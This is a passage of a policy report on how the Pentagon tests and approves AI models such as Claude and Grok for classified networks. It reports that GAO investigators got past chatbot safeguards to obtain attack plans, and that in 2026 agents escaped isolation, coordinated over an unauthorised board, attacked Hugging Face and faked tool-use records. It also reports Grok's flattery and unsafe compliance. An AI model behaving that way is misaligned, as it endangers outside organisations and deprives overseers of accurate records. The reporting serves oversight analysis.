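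IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* reports that the researchers counted the school as a target if the model's box covered the building or its marked point fell inside the outline. A large box covering both the school and the neighbouring compound might therefore count. The images dated from 2024 and 2025 and showed a wall between the two sites, so outdated images do not explain why the models marked the school. The experiment is not evidence that Claude chose the school in the real strike.

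It is also unclear how far the results apply to actual weapons. Vals AI did not set out to measure how accurate the models' targeting was, whether it would be legal in war, or how well the models would fit into US military procedures. UA.News' *Vals startup finds AI can be induced to label civilians as targets* reports that general-purpose models are currently too slow for live drone targeting, and that the researchers saw a more immediate risk of someone using them to label combat footage and train other targeting systems.

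Anthropic said the examples were "very clearly" against its rules and that it bans users who do this. It said it had started work on more safeguards before the report came out, and that it does not consider today's models reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. It also argued that the study measured Claude's image recognition, not its competence in a real military operation. OpenAI said it prohibits such uses of its public models and is developing safeguards against misuse involving drones. Google said it had not designed its models for these purposes. xAI and DeepSeek did not respond to Bloomberg, and the Pentagon said it does not comment on external reports.

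### The Government Accountability Office's chatbot study

In spring 2026, GAO covertly tested whether ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok would help someone plan an attack. Its report is dated 16 October and became public on 18 November, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*. Senator Maggie Hassan, a Democrat, requested the work.

Investigators chose the four chatbots using survey and web traffic data. They randomly assigned two to a scenario involving mass casualties and two to one involving economic harm. They tested each chatbot once, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*. The report does not identify which chatbot gave which answers, and GAO withheld the prompts and methods.

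The safeguards on all four platforms worked at first, with measures such as refusing requests, removing information or suspending an account. Investigators still got past them and obtained usable information from each chatbot in less than 12 hours of testing. They put the plans together from the chatbots' answers, outside sources and their own experience, then consulted experts. GAO judged the plans "largely viable", although some of the chatbots' answers contained mistakes.

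The companies raised several objections. Anthropic questioned whether the chatbots offered any advantage over an ordinary internet search, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks*. GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful but said it was outside the investigation's scope. It also agreed with Anthropic that there were too few trials for statistical significance and that the results could not be used to rank the chatbots.

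OpenAI complained that the report did not consistently separate ChatGPT's contribution from what investigators had added. The company later gave its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, the requests behind 325 responses, and it generally refused more often and offered safer alternatives. OpenAI ran that check itself, and the report does not independently confirm the results. Google said GAO had tested earlier models. All four companies described work to strengthen their safeguards.

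In GAO's study, the four chatbots often passed a refusal test, but all of them failed a manipulation test. The manipulation failures are more worrying for a military buyer because they show that determined people can get around a model's safeguards. They do not show how often such people would succeed, because each chatbot had only one manipulation test.

### Public and government versions

Both studies tested products that anyone can use. The Pentagon has access to some versions made for government customers, which Vals AI's researchers could not test. Those versions may have different safeguards, even where the underlying model is the same.

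Refusal training changes the model itself, so its effects remain when someone copies the model to another network. A *classifier* is a separate program that checks requests or answers and can block them, and an installation can run without it. None of Vals AI's requests triggered a blocking classifier, so all the refusals came from the models themselves. If a government version uses the same model without further training, it would probably behave similarly. If the developer has trained it to refuse less, Vals AI's rates would overstate how often it refuses.

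Testers do not always see the final product either. OpenAI said it had fixed the jailbreak that the UK's AI Security Institute found in GPT-5.5, but the institute could not verify the final configuration. For earlier tests in 2025, OpenAI gave the institute models without safeguards, CyberScoop reported. Testing an unprotected model is a sensible way to learn what it can do, but it gives little evidence of how well the finished product resists misuse.

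The companies replied that GAO tested old versions. That is a reasonable answer for the public, who get new models quickly, but it is less reassuring for classified users, who receive updates later and may still be running the version that failed. The Ukrainian news site 24tv.ua's *Це доступно кожному* notes that it is also unknown whether the safeguards companies promised after Vals AI's study will extend to military use.

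### Why buyers and developers count refusals differently

A developer usually cannot tell who is using its public chatbot. If someone uploads a drone image and asks where the soldiers are, the safest response is to refuse, and a refusal test counts that as a pass. But a military intelligence analyst may ask the same question as part of a lawful assignment, and then the refusal is a fault in a product the Pentagon bought.

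The same disagreement applies to tests of skill. In September 2026 Anthropic published tests of how well AI models perform steps in a "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to attacking it and assessing the result. The tests accompanied a report on people misusing AI for surveillance and weapons development. A company worried about misuse would see a high score as a warning, while a military that wants help with targeting would see it as a reason to buy.

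The Pentagon has treated refusals as a problem. It cited Claude's refusals in court, and a disputed version of OpenAI's contract calls for "minimal refusal rates".

A military buyer should still want a model to refuse some requests, because the law of armed conflict binds the military too. It therefore cannot count every refusal as a failure. In Vals AI's drone images, a public developer would count any marked target as a failure, while a military buyer could accept a marked tank but should reject a marked ambulance. A refusal rate alone does not show whether the model can distinguish between the two.

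### An invented example with 12 tests

Suppose a developer runs 12 safety tests on a model and the model fails eight. It fails five of those because it answers requests about weapons and targeting instead of refusing them. A military buyer wants those answers, so it counts the five as passes.

| Kind of test | Number of tests | Passes for a public product | Passes for the military buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
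| Refusal | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Manipulation | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Flattery | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Accuracy | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Conduct as an agent | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **12** | **4** | **9** |

The score rises from 4 of 12 to 9 of 12 without any change in the model's answers, so a critic could truthfully say that the model failed most of its tests, and the buyer that it passed three quarters of them. Both would count the three remaining failures, one each of manipulation, flattery and factual error, as faults. One of them could be serious enough to rule the model out despite the nine passes.

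The score also depends on the thresholds. Suppose 4 of 100 manipulation attempts succeeded in the test the model failed, and the developer allowed only one. A limit of five would turn that failure into a pass and raise the buyer's score to 10. The buyer's count also assumes that all five refusal tests involved lawful requests. If one had involved a request for help attacking a hospital, the buyer should count the model's compliance as a failure too.

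The tests may have used a different version of the model from the one on the classified network. If the developer tested the model with a filter on its answers and the military runs it without one, the test scores don't describe the installed system.

Saying that a model "failed most tests" therefore means little without the list of tests, the thresholds and the version tested. The same applies to the findings behind other agencies' warnings about Grok. Some failing grades are given to companies rather than models, such as those the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral.

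## The separate approvals a system needs, and who can accept a failed test

A failed safety test does not by itself keep a model off a classified network. Someone has to decide what to do about the result, and who decides depends on which approval the model needs. "Approved for classified use" can mean that the Pentagon has signed a contract for a model, that a security official has let it run on a network, or that a commander may use it for a particular job. A model can have one of these approvals without the others. Claude, for example, ran on classified networks before Anthropic had its own Pentagon agreement.

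### Five decisions that people call approval

| Decision | Who decides | Evidence considered | Does a failed safety evaluation stop it? | Main rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract award | The contracting office, with more senior officials for large sums | The company's proposal and any tests the office asks for | It may | Section 4022 of title 10, for prototypes |
| Authorization to operate | The authorizing official for the system | A security assessment, a list of defects and a repair plan | It may, but the official can accept the risk | Instruction 8510.01, alongside a newer framework from 2025 |
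| Operational testing | Testers report, then the official in charge of the purchase decides | Trials with military users in realistic conditions | It may; for major programmes, the law requires a completed test but not a good result | Section 4171 of title 10 |
| Permission for a particular use | The commander or the head of the agency | The mission, legal advice and the system's known limits | It may | The law of armed conflict, military doctrine and a presidential memorandum of June 2026 |
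| Review of an autonomous weapon | Three senior officials, before development and again before fielding | Test results, safeguards and a legal review | It should, unless the Deputy Secretary waives the review | Directive 3000.09, 2023 edition |

A chatbot that drafts reports needs a contract, an authorization and permission for the work it does. The two decisions with the most demanding tests don't usually apply to it, because it is not a weapon and a small prototype agreement does not make it a major programme.

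### How an official authorizes a system

An authorization to operate is a named official's written acceptance of the security risk of running a system on a network. The Pentagon reaches that decision through the Risk Management Framework, which has seven steps: prepare, categorize, select, implement, assess, authorize and monitor. In the first four, staff work out how sensitive the system is, choose its security controls and put them in place. Controls are requirements such as limiting who can log in, encrypting stored data or recording what users do.

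The rest of the process deals with what goes wrong:

1. An assessor checks whether each control works, by reading documents, interviewing staff and testing the system.
2. The assessor lists the controls that fail and rates how serious each defect is.
3. The system's owner writes a repair plan, which the Pentagon calls a "plan of action and milestones". It gives each defect a fix, a person responsible and a deadline.
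4. The authorizing official weighs the *residual risk*, meaning the risk that remains after any repairs and workarounds.
5. The official signs an authorization, signs one with conditions, or refuses.
6. The owner monitors the system and works through the repair plan while people use it.

Suppose an office wants a chatbot on SIPRNet to summarise intelligence reports. The assessor finds that two administrators share an account, that one software component is out of date, and that the logs do not record which documents the chatbot opened. The office separates the accounts immediately and promises to replace the component within 60 days, but fixing the logs will take six months. The authorizing official might decide that the office needs the summaries and that the risk is tolerable in the meantime, because every user is cleared to see the documents. The official could then authorize the chatbot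 to go live before the other two defects are fixed.

This decision, called *risk acceptance*, does not depend on a numerical pass mark, but more serious defects can require a more senior signature. Under the 2014 edition of Instruction 8510.01, the framework's governing document, an official needed permission from the chief information officer of the military department or agency to authorize a system with "high" or "very high" risks.

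This approach makes sense because every large computer system has defects, and a rule that allowed none would leave staff using older systems that also have defects. But the official has to understand what harm a defect could do, which is harder to judge for a language model's behaviour than for a shared password.

### What a security assessment can miss

The controls mainly protect data and machines, so an assessor could find that a chatbot's controls all work even if it invents sources or agrees with whatever an analyst suggests.

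Of all safety evaluations, manipulation tests fit the security authorization process best, because they can expose security breaches, such as a hidden instruction in a captured document making an agent copy files to the wrong place. Flattery and factual errors are harder to fit in. An authorizing official can ask about them, but a security assessment will not necessarily bring them to the official's attention.

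The Pentagon has adapted the process for some AI tools. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026. Under it, teams writing proprietary software may use only AI services that meet the requirements of the Pentagon's AI Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide and have explicit cybersecurity approval. They must treat AI-generated code as unverified, and a person must approve any AI-generated change to a function that affects security or safety.

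The instruction therefore covers both the tool and its output. But it applies to software development, so it would not require the same checks on a chatbot's summary of an intelligence report.

### Changes to the framework since 2025

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon introduced the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct, a faster approach to the same problem. The law firm Akin Gump wrote in Akin Gump's *The Department of Defense Introduces Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct* (2025) that it replaces the Risk Management Framework. The official documents suggest a less complete break. A chart in the Department of Defense's *Cyber Security Risk Management Construct* matches its five phases to the old steps:

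| New phase | Steps of the Risk Management Framework |
|---|---|
| Design | Prepare, categorize, select |
| Build | Implement |
| Test | Assess |
| Onboard | Authorize |
| Operations | Monitor |

Instruction 8510.01 also still appeared in CSIAC's *DoW Cybersecurity Policy Chart* (2025), an official list of policies from November, after the announcement. The new construct probably changed how staff carry out the process, while the old instruction still set the formal rules, at least until November. The September 2026 instruction on software still requires formal approval, so the new construct has not ended authorization.

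MeriTalk's *DOD Unveils New Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct* lists the construct's ten principles, two of which matter especially for AI models. One is continuous monitoring with "real-time authority to operate". Officials would watch a system's condition as it runs instead of relying on an occasional review, which suits software that changes often. But a new version of a model might flatter its users more without triggering any security alert.

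The other principle is *reciprocity*, which means accepting another organisation's assessment instead of repeating it. GovCIO Media's *New DOW Cyber Construct Aims for ‘Machine-Speed’ Defense* adds that organisations are also meant to share their "risk determinations". Reciprocity saves work and makes sense for security, since the same software on similar machines will have similar weaknesses. It makes less sense for a model's behaviour, because an army test on supply records tells the navy little about how well the model analyses satellite images.

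### The January 2026 strategy memorandum

Hegseth set the current policy on speed in a memorandum of 9 January 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026). He ordered the Pentagon to become an "AI-first" force and started seven projects to set the pace. One is a network of AI agents for work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Another is GenAI.mil, which he wanted to reach staff "at all classification levels", although the portal has so far served unclassified work.

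Hegseth told the CDAO to arrange with vendors for the latest models to reach military users within 30 days of their public release. He made this a "primary procurement criterion" for future purchases. The CDAO must also measure how fast the seven projects deploy their systems and report the results every month. Future funding is to depend mainly on how much people use an AI system and how it affects their missions.

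Thirty days is long enough for some tests, since the UK's AI Security Institute and GAO both got past models' safeguards within hours. But repairing a flaw, testing the repair and trying the model with military users on a closed network take longer than finding the flaw, and a strict 30-day limit would put time pressure on all three.

**Waivers.** The memorandum tells officials to remove "blockers" in areas that include authorizations to operate, testing and certification. Hegseth told staff to approach decisions about risk as if the country were at war. He also ordered Michael, the research under secretary, to set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with authority to waive any requirement not set by statute. In a speech that month, Hegseth said the Pentagon now treated such barriers as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences", according to Air University's *War Department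 SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

The board cannot waive the rules that Congress wrote, such as those on competition for prototypes or operational tests of major weapons. Instruction 8510.01 and Directive 3000.09 are the Pentagon's own policies, so the board could in principle waive parts of them. The memorandum does not require the board to publish its waivers, so outsiders cannot easily learn how often it uses this power.

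Hegseth wrote in the memorandum that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". AI researchers use *alignment* to mean how closely a model's behaviour matches what people intend. If he meant that, he was telling staff to accept models that sometimes misbehave. But the memorandum does not define the word, and he may have meant agreement between government offices. NPR's account of his January speech quotes almost the same sentence after a complaint about slow committees. The memorandum contains no estimate of either risk.

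**Lawful use.** Hegseth wanted models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave the Pentagon's head of acquisition 180 days, until 8 July 2026, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. He also rejected "ideological 'tuning'" that interferes with truthful answers, and gave the CDAO 90 days to create benchmarks for "model objectivity", which was to be another primary procurement criterion. The memorandum has no equivalent criterion for safety.

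Hegseth has since applied similar ideas to weapons that shoot down drones. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, a memorandum he signed on 28 September 2026 requires commanders to weigh the risk of delay against the risk of using a system. Officials must grant interim or conditional approvals when tests point to low or manageable risk, and anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to a central task force. Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Hegseth reissued the guidance in November.

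The September memorandum illustrates how risk acceptance can favour approval, although it does not cover chatbots. Delay also carries risks, especially for troops under attack from drones. But if an official has to justify a refusal to superiors and can approve with less explanation, approval becomes the easier choice when the evidence is unclear.

### Operational testing and the cuts of 2025

In an operational test, ordinary military users try a system in conditions close to a real mission. This approval stage is the most likely to reveal that a chatbot misleads busy analysts, because testers can watch how people use its answers.

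Congress created the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to assess the Pentagon's weapons independently. The office oversees tests of major programmes and reports to the Secretary of Defense and to Congress. Under section 4171 of title 10, a major programme cannot move to full production until its initial operational test is complete. The director can report that a weapon performed badly but cannot veto its purchase.

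In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 people to about 45. He said that an internal review had found redundant work and that the change would save more than $300 million a year. The Pentagon signed its agreements with the four AI developers within the next two months.

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute criticised both decisions in an interview with DefenseScoop. She said testing and risk assessment normally take much longer than the timescale of those four awards. She argued from public test results that the models would probably fall short of the standards for systems supporting critical military work. She accepted that some research and experimental contracts might not need such testing, but thought these awards did because the Pentagon had linked them to "critical national security challenges".

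Her argument is strongest on the loss of independent staff. The test results are old, and the developers have since replaced the models tested several times. It is also unclear how much the office would have tested chatbots even at its former size, because the rule for major programmes does not cover such prototypes.

Testing does not have to slow a purchase down. In December 2025, GAO compared the Pentagon's test policies with those of companies that develop complex products quickly. These companies involve testers early, test repeatedly and collect users' opinions throughout. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Gaps in DOD Testing Policies*, GAO found little of this in the policies for the types of programme that account for most weapons spending, but more in the policies for software. The Pentagon accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one.

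### Permission for a particular use

After a security official authorizes a system, commanders and agency heads still decide what their staff may do with it. A model that is safe enough to draft a travel order may not be safe enough to help choose a target. Contract terms that allow "any lawful use" make that decision more important, because they remove the developer's limits on how the model is used.

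The rules for these decisions changed in June 2026, when President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026) rescinded the Biden administration's National Security Memorandum 25 of 2024 and its associated guidance. A separate framework under the Biden memorandum had banned some uses of AI and required agencies to test "high-impact" systems before using them, although an agency's chief AI officer could grant waivers.

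In a memorandum, Trump ordered officials to write a new policy for AI in national security systems by early September, and standard methods for testing those systems by early October. He also required AI systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", but the memorandum sets no threshold that a model must reach. Commanders and agency heads remain responsible for using the systems lawfully.

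Trump also ordered agencies to make sure that no company can disable a system they depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. This protects the military from a supplier that changes its mind during a war. But a developer that discovers a dangerous fault also needs approval before it can send a major fix to the classified version, which it wouldn't need for the public one.

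NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story from June 2026, reports that the Pentagon approved a revision of the military's targeting doctrine in April without announcing it. A new chapter on the future envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", whereas currently a person initiates them. The chapter acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for ethical guidelines, but does not provide them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself.

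### Directive 3000.09 and autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09 is the Pentagon's policy on weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action. Its current public edition, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators use "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires realistic tests, and senior officials must review most autonomous designs before development and again before fielding. The Deputy Secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, but not the legal review.

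A chatbot on a classified network will usually fall outside the directive's senior review, even if it helps with targeting. If a model suggests ten targets and an officer chooses one for a missile, the officer has selected the target, so the missile does not count as an autonomous weapon. But the officer may have only seconds to consider the suggestions, so the model could strongly influence the strike without anyone having reviewed it as part of a weapon.

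Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* argues that people often confuse the terms for different degrees of autonomy, and that this confusion could lead to dangerous oversights when the military deploys a weapon. The article recommends tightening the definitions and keeping most of the Pentagon's directive.

Trump's June memorandum gave Hegseth 90 days to update the directive and required him to review it every year after that. A week later, Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, wrote to Hegseth that he was concerned a rapid revision could put service members and allies at risk. He asked how the Pentagon would reduce the danger if it shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgement (Gallego, 2026).

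The deadline passed in early September. At the end of that month the Pentagon had still not published a new version, according to *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, a Romanian article in Adevărul that relays reporting by The Washington Post. The article also says that the United States and Russia pushed to weaken a draft agreement on autonomous weapons at UN negotiations in Geneva. Negotiators removed a requirement that a person verify AI-identified targets before an attack. This may hint at what American officials want from the new directive, but governments often reject international limits that they keep in their own rules.

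### The Government Accountability Office's review of October 2026

On 14 October 2026 GAO published a review of how the Pentagon applies its principles for responsible AI. It surveyed officials about ten of the more than 300 AI projects under way, including tools to identify targets, process surveillance and help with tactical decisions. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, an NPR story, gives the main answers:

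- Officials on six of the ten projects had identified risks in using the system in an operational environment.
- Officials on four said that their project's requirements did not align with the Pentagon's responsible AI tenets.
- Officials on three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.

A careful team should find risks, so the first result is not necessarily a bad sign. The other two are more worrying. An official who accepts a known risk usually relies on someone to watch for problems later, and three projects could not confirm that anyone would.

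Most of the ten projects had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets, but ten are too few to describe the whole programme, and some were at an early stage. The answers came from people involved in the projects, who might understate problems. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* describes the respondents as ten parts of the department, while NPR describes them as ten officials.

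The six tenets come from a 2021 memorandum and cover matters such as oversight, verification and monitoring. They are not binding, so a project that ignores one does not automatically lose its approval. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR, "It's a memo, right, at the end of the day," but added that the department had signalled that staff should implement it.

The Pentagon has few people to help projects follow the tenets. Its Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten authorised posts in February 2026, and officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. As of April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's responsible AI plan were incomplete, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). A council that coordinates the work stopped meeting in late 2024 and did not resume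 until August 2025. Four parts of the department told GAO they had problems during the gap that more collaboration could have eased.

The division belongs to the CDAO, which the Pentagon has moved under Michael, whom Hegseth told to set up the Barrier Removal Board. This could help Michael build safeguards into projects early, but it also puts the people who promote caution under an official ordered to remove delays. The structure may have changed again in October, when Soldier Systems (2026) carried an announcement from a new "Super Intelligence Office" that supports the Maven Smart System. According to the announcement, existing programmes would continue "under the new banner", so the office may be the CDAO renamed.

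GAO recommended giving the council a formal charter and dealing with the division's staffing needs. The Pentagon agreed with both recommendations but had not carried them out by 22 October, only eight days after publication. NPR asked when it would do so and received no reply.

### Whether the agent incidents of summer 2026 changed any approval

In summer 2026 several developers disclosed that their AI agents had left test environments or attacked outside organisations. The largest known incident involved about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation but communicated through an unauthorised message board. Roughly 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An independent review published on 26 August, summarised in MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Lawmakers Call for Swift Action on AI Safeguards*, found that agents had successfully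 faked records of their use of software tools in about 7% of the transcripts examined, though on a small scale.

That last finding matters for authorizations to operate because continuous monitoring depends on accurate records of what a system has done. If an agent can falsify some of those records, an official watching the system could miss behaviour that should lead to its removal.

No public evidence shows that the incidents led the Pentagon to delay, restrict or withdraw an approval. ChatGPT Mil went live on GenAI.mil five days after the review came out, and the move away from Claude on classified networks continued in September, as Vincent reported. The Pentagon could have added conditions without announcing them. In August, Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that the White House and AI companies were working on secret safety measures.

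Members of Congress have asked for more oversight. On 21 September three Democratic senators wrote to defence officials that "recent events" had increased their concern about adopting AI faster than the department could govern it. *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations* (Briseño, 2026) describes their worry that this had contributed to faulty military operations, so the letter may not have been a response to the developers' agents. A bill introduced in October would create reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*).

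### The British Ministry of Defence's approach

The UK Ministry of Defence published the first part of its directive *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (JSP 936) in November 2024. The directive requires each main defence organisation to name a senior officer responsible for its use of AI. Teams must assess the ethical risks of each project, and projects with greater risks need more senior approval.

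JSP 936's requirements are internal rules that British teams must follow, whereas the American responsible AI tenets come from a memorandum. But JSP 936 doesn't set a universal pass mark for models either, so British officials also have to judge how much risk to accept. Finding out how closely British teams follow the directive would take a review like GAO's.

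## Why Grok was approved despite safety warnings

In February 2026 the Pentagon agreed to use Grok on classified systems, although the National Security Agency (NSA), the General Services Administration (GSA) and the Pentagon's Responsible AI Division had already raised concerns about it. Neither the agreement nor any official's written acceptance of Grok's risks is public.

The main source is The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot*, published on 27 February 2026, a few days after news of the deal. It relies on unnamed officials and on a GSA report that the agency does not appear to have published. According to GigaLaw's summary of the article, *Federal Agency Officials Warn About Safety for Grok Chatbot*, the warnings came before the Pentagon's decision. It is unclear how many of the people who made the deal had read the warnings.

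### Who reviewed Grok and what they found

The Pentagon's AI office, the CDAO, declined to pursue any use of Grok during the Biden administration. People familiar with the matter told The Wall Street Journal that xAI made Grok's training data difficult to trace, and that Grok did not follow federal standards for responsible AI and had weak safety guardrails. They also said xAI had done too little *red teaming*, in which a company attacks its own product to find weaknesses. The complaints about data and red teaming concern xAI's practices, so a new version of Grok would not by itself have resolved them.

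In November 2024, a classified NSA review of several language models found security concerns with Grok that it did not find with others, including Claude. The findings deterred some parts of the Pentagon from using Grok. The public accounts do not describe the concerns or name the version reviewed. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, so the NSA must have examined an earlier model. The review is therefore weaker evidence about the product the Pentagon chose in 2026, although some of the problems may have persisted.

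GSA reached two different decisions about Grok. Its chief AI officer, Zach Whitman, told FedScoop that the agency had set up a safety team and a red-teaming method for approving "families" of models. The team studied how well models withstood attacks and how readily they spread hate speech. A deal with xAI reportedly fell through in summer 2025 after Grok posted antisemitic and pro-Hitler content, but a GSA official said the agency had kept testing the model and looked for the root cause, according to Datamation.

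In September 2025 GSA (2025) announced that federal agencies could have Grok for $0.42 each. *GSA Clears xAI’s Grok 4 for Federal Use in 42-Cent OneGov Deal*, a Particle.news digest of other outlets' reporting, says that the safety team had reviewed Grok 3 and Grok 4 and found Grok 4 suitable under GSA's guidelines. While GSA offered Grok to other agencies, it kept the model off USAi, its platform for federal employees to try out different models, because internal safety tests were still going on, according to Briefly's *Trump administration has yet to implement Elon Musk's Grok*.

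GSA's later report was much harsher. The News International's *Elon Musk’s Grok faces scrutiny from federal agencies amid Pentagon-Anthropic standoff* quotes the report's finding that Grok 4 did not meet the "safety and alignment expectations" for general federal use. GSA called the model "sycophantic and susceptible to corruption by biased data" and found that its failures went beyond unusual cases and reflected "a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations".

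*Compliance* here means doing what the user asks. An "unguarded configuration" is probably the model without extra filters or protective instructions, so the finding applies more to the model itself than to a finished product with those protections. If the September review tested Grok with protections in place, that could partly explain why the two verdicts differed. GSA may also have used stricter tests the second time, or xAI may have changed the model in between.

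Matthew Johnson's Responsible AI Division at the Pentagon sent memos up the chain of command about Grok's safety problems, questioning whether the model was in line with government ethics and standards. Johnson stepped down in mid-February, partly because he thought safety had become an afterthought, people familiar with the matter said. Johnson did not confirm this when The Wall Street Journal contacted him, but pointed to a LinkedIn post that praised his team and mentioned "impossible situations".

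| Reviewer and date | Version of Grok | Subject | Result | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDAO, Biden administration | Not named | Training data, federal standards, guardrails, red teaming | Declined to use Grok | Unnamed sources |
| NSA, November 2024 | Not named, but earlier than Grok 4 | Security of several models | Concerns that other models did not raise | Unnamed sources on a classified review |
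| GSA, by September 2025 | Grok 3 and Grok 4 | Safety | Grok 4 suitable under GSA's guidelines | A digest of press reports |
| GSA, by February 2026 | Grok 4 | Safety and alignment | Below the standard for general federal use | Press quotations from the report |
| Responsible AI Division, by February 2026 | Not named | Safety and ethics | Concerns sent to superiors | Unnamed sources |

People who had reviewed Grok in the government setting told The Wall Street Journal that it was more susceptible to data poisoning than other models in recent tests. They did not describe the tests, so it is unclear whether the weakness lay in Grok's training data or in the way it handled misleading documents.

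### The missing count of failed tests

None of these accounts gives the number of tests, a pass mark or a score. The passages quoted from GSA's report give only verdicts, and a model can fall below an overall standard by failing most of the tests or only a few serious ones. No documented count therefore supports the statement that Grok "failed most safety evaluations" before its approval.

GAO published its covert chatbot study in November 2026, but it ran the tests after the Pentagon's deal. The results also do not support comparisons between Grok and its rivals, as MeriTalk reported.

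### Replies from officials and xAI

GSA's administrator, Ed Forst, took his agency's concerns to the White House in late December and early January, according to The Insider's Russian-language account of a *WSJ* report. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, contacted a senior xAI executive and was satisfied by his assurance that the company was working on the problems. GSA nevertheless suspended its own staff's use of Grok for several months, and other agencies showed very little interest in it.

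Hegseth announced in a speech on 12 January that Grok would join the Pentagon's networks. Days earlier, Grok had caused an international outcry by generating sexualised images of real people without their consent. Malaysia and Indonesia had blocked it, and Britain's online safety regulator opened an investigation on the day of the speech, Michigan Public reported.

Josh Gruenbaum, who runs GSA's purchasing service, said the agency had followed its established procedures and rigorously evaluated models, including xAI's. Sean Parnell, a Pentagon spokesman, called xAI a "national champion" and said the department looked forward to putting Grok on GenAI.mil, the unclassified portal. Neither official disputed GSA's findings in his published statement. GSA officials had meanwhile been told to put xAI's logo on USAi, which displayed the logo but did not offer Grok.

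Musk and xAI did not respond to The Wall Street Journal. xAI's most relevant defence was to tell Wiles that it had a separate government platform and that safety fixes were under way, according to Particle.news. A separate platform can store data more securely, add filters and give the model different instructions, but if it runs the same underlying model, it may have the same tendency to agree with users. No independent test of the government version is public.

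xAI, by then called SpaceXAI, gave a fuller answer when GAO published its study in November. Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* quotes the company as saying it had improved "every layer of our technology stack" since the tests. It had changed Grok's training, added ways to block manipulation, and configured the model to refuse criminal requests even when the user hides the intent. These changes address refusals and manipulation but not flattery. It is also unclear whether they apply to the classified version, since a military customer may not want a model that refuses more often.

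### Senator Warren's letter

In a letter dated 15 March 2026, Warren (2026) asked Hegseth how the Pentagon would deal with the risks. The letter relies on The Wall Street Journal for the NSA's and GSA's findings, so it does not independently confirm them. Citing other reports, it adds that hundreds of thousands of Grok conversations appeared in Google's search results in 2025, and that a former defence employee told NBC News that xAI was a late addition to that year's Pentagon awards.

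Warren made ten requests. She asked for the agreement and for the Pentagon's communications with Musk and xAI. She wanted to know what would stop Grok from leaking secrets or giving corrupted answers, and whether the Pentagon had required xAI to fix the problems that the NSA, GSA and Johnson had identified. She also asked about the plans for using Grok in critical operations, the protections against mistaken targeting, and whether the Pentagon had put Grok through its usual test and evaluation process.

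Senator Elizabeth Warren's office added in a press release the next day, *Warren Raises Questions About Pentagon Granting Classified Access to Elon Musk’s Grok* (2026), that Johnson's memos had reportedly received "little to no attention". The letter does not include that claim.

Warren asked the Pentagon to reply by 30 March. It does not appear to have done so publicly, though it may have sent a private or classified answer. In July she was still asking how the department tests and compares models, so any reply probably did not resolve that question.

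### Grok's classified use since the deal

Reports describe what the Pentagon may do with Grok in much more detail than what it has done. According to Particle.news, the Times reported that the approval covers secret intelligence analysis, weapons development and battlefield operations. Engadget's *The US military will reportedly use Elon Musk's Grok AI*, citing Axios, says officials admitted from the start that replacing Claude with Grok would be difficult because they considered Grok less advanced and less reliable.

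Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reports that in early June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements for Claude on classified systems. Michael's September figure for the work moved off Claude does not show how much went to Grok.

Officials found Grok good at imitating an adversary, which is useful in war games, and this is the clearest evidence that it suited a particular task. Particle.news adds that several agencies had cut their everyday use of Grok and kept it mainly for this purpose. Particle.news doesn't specify whether those games took place on classified networks.

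### The argument for approval

The Pentagon has not published a full defence of its decision. Officials' statements and Hegseth's January strategy suggest an argument with four premises:

1. The failed tests concern public use, which differs from military use.
2. The closed network and human review contain the remaining risk.
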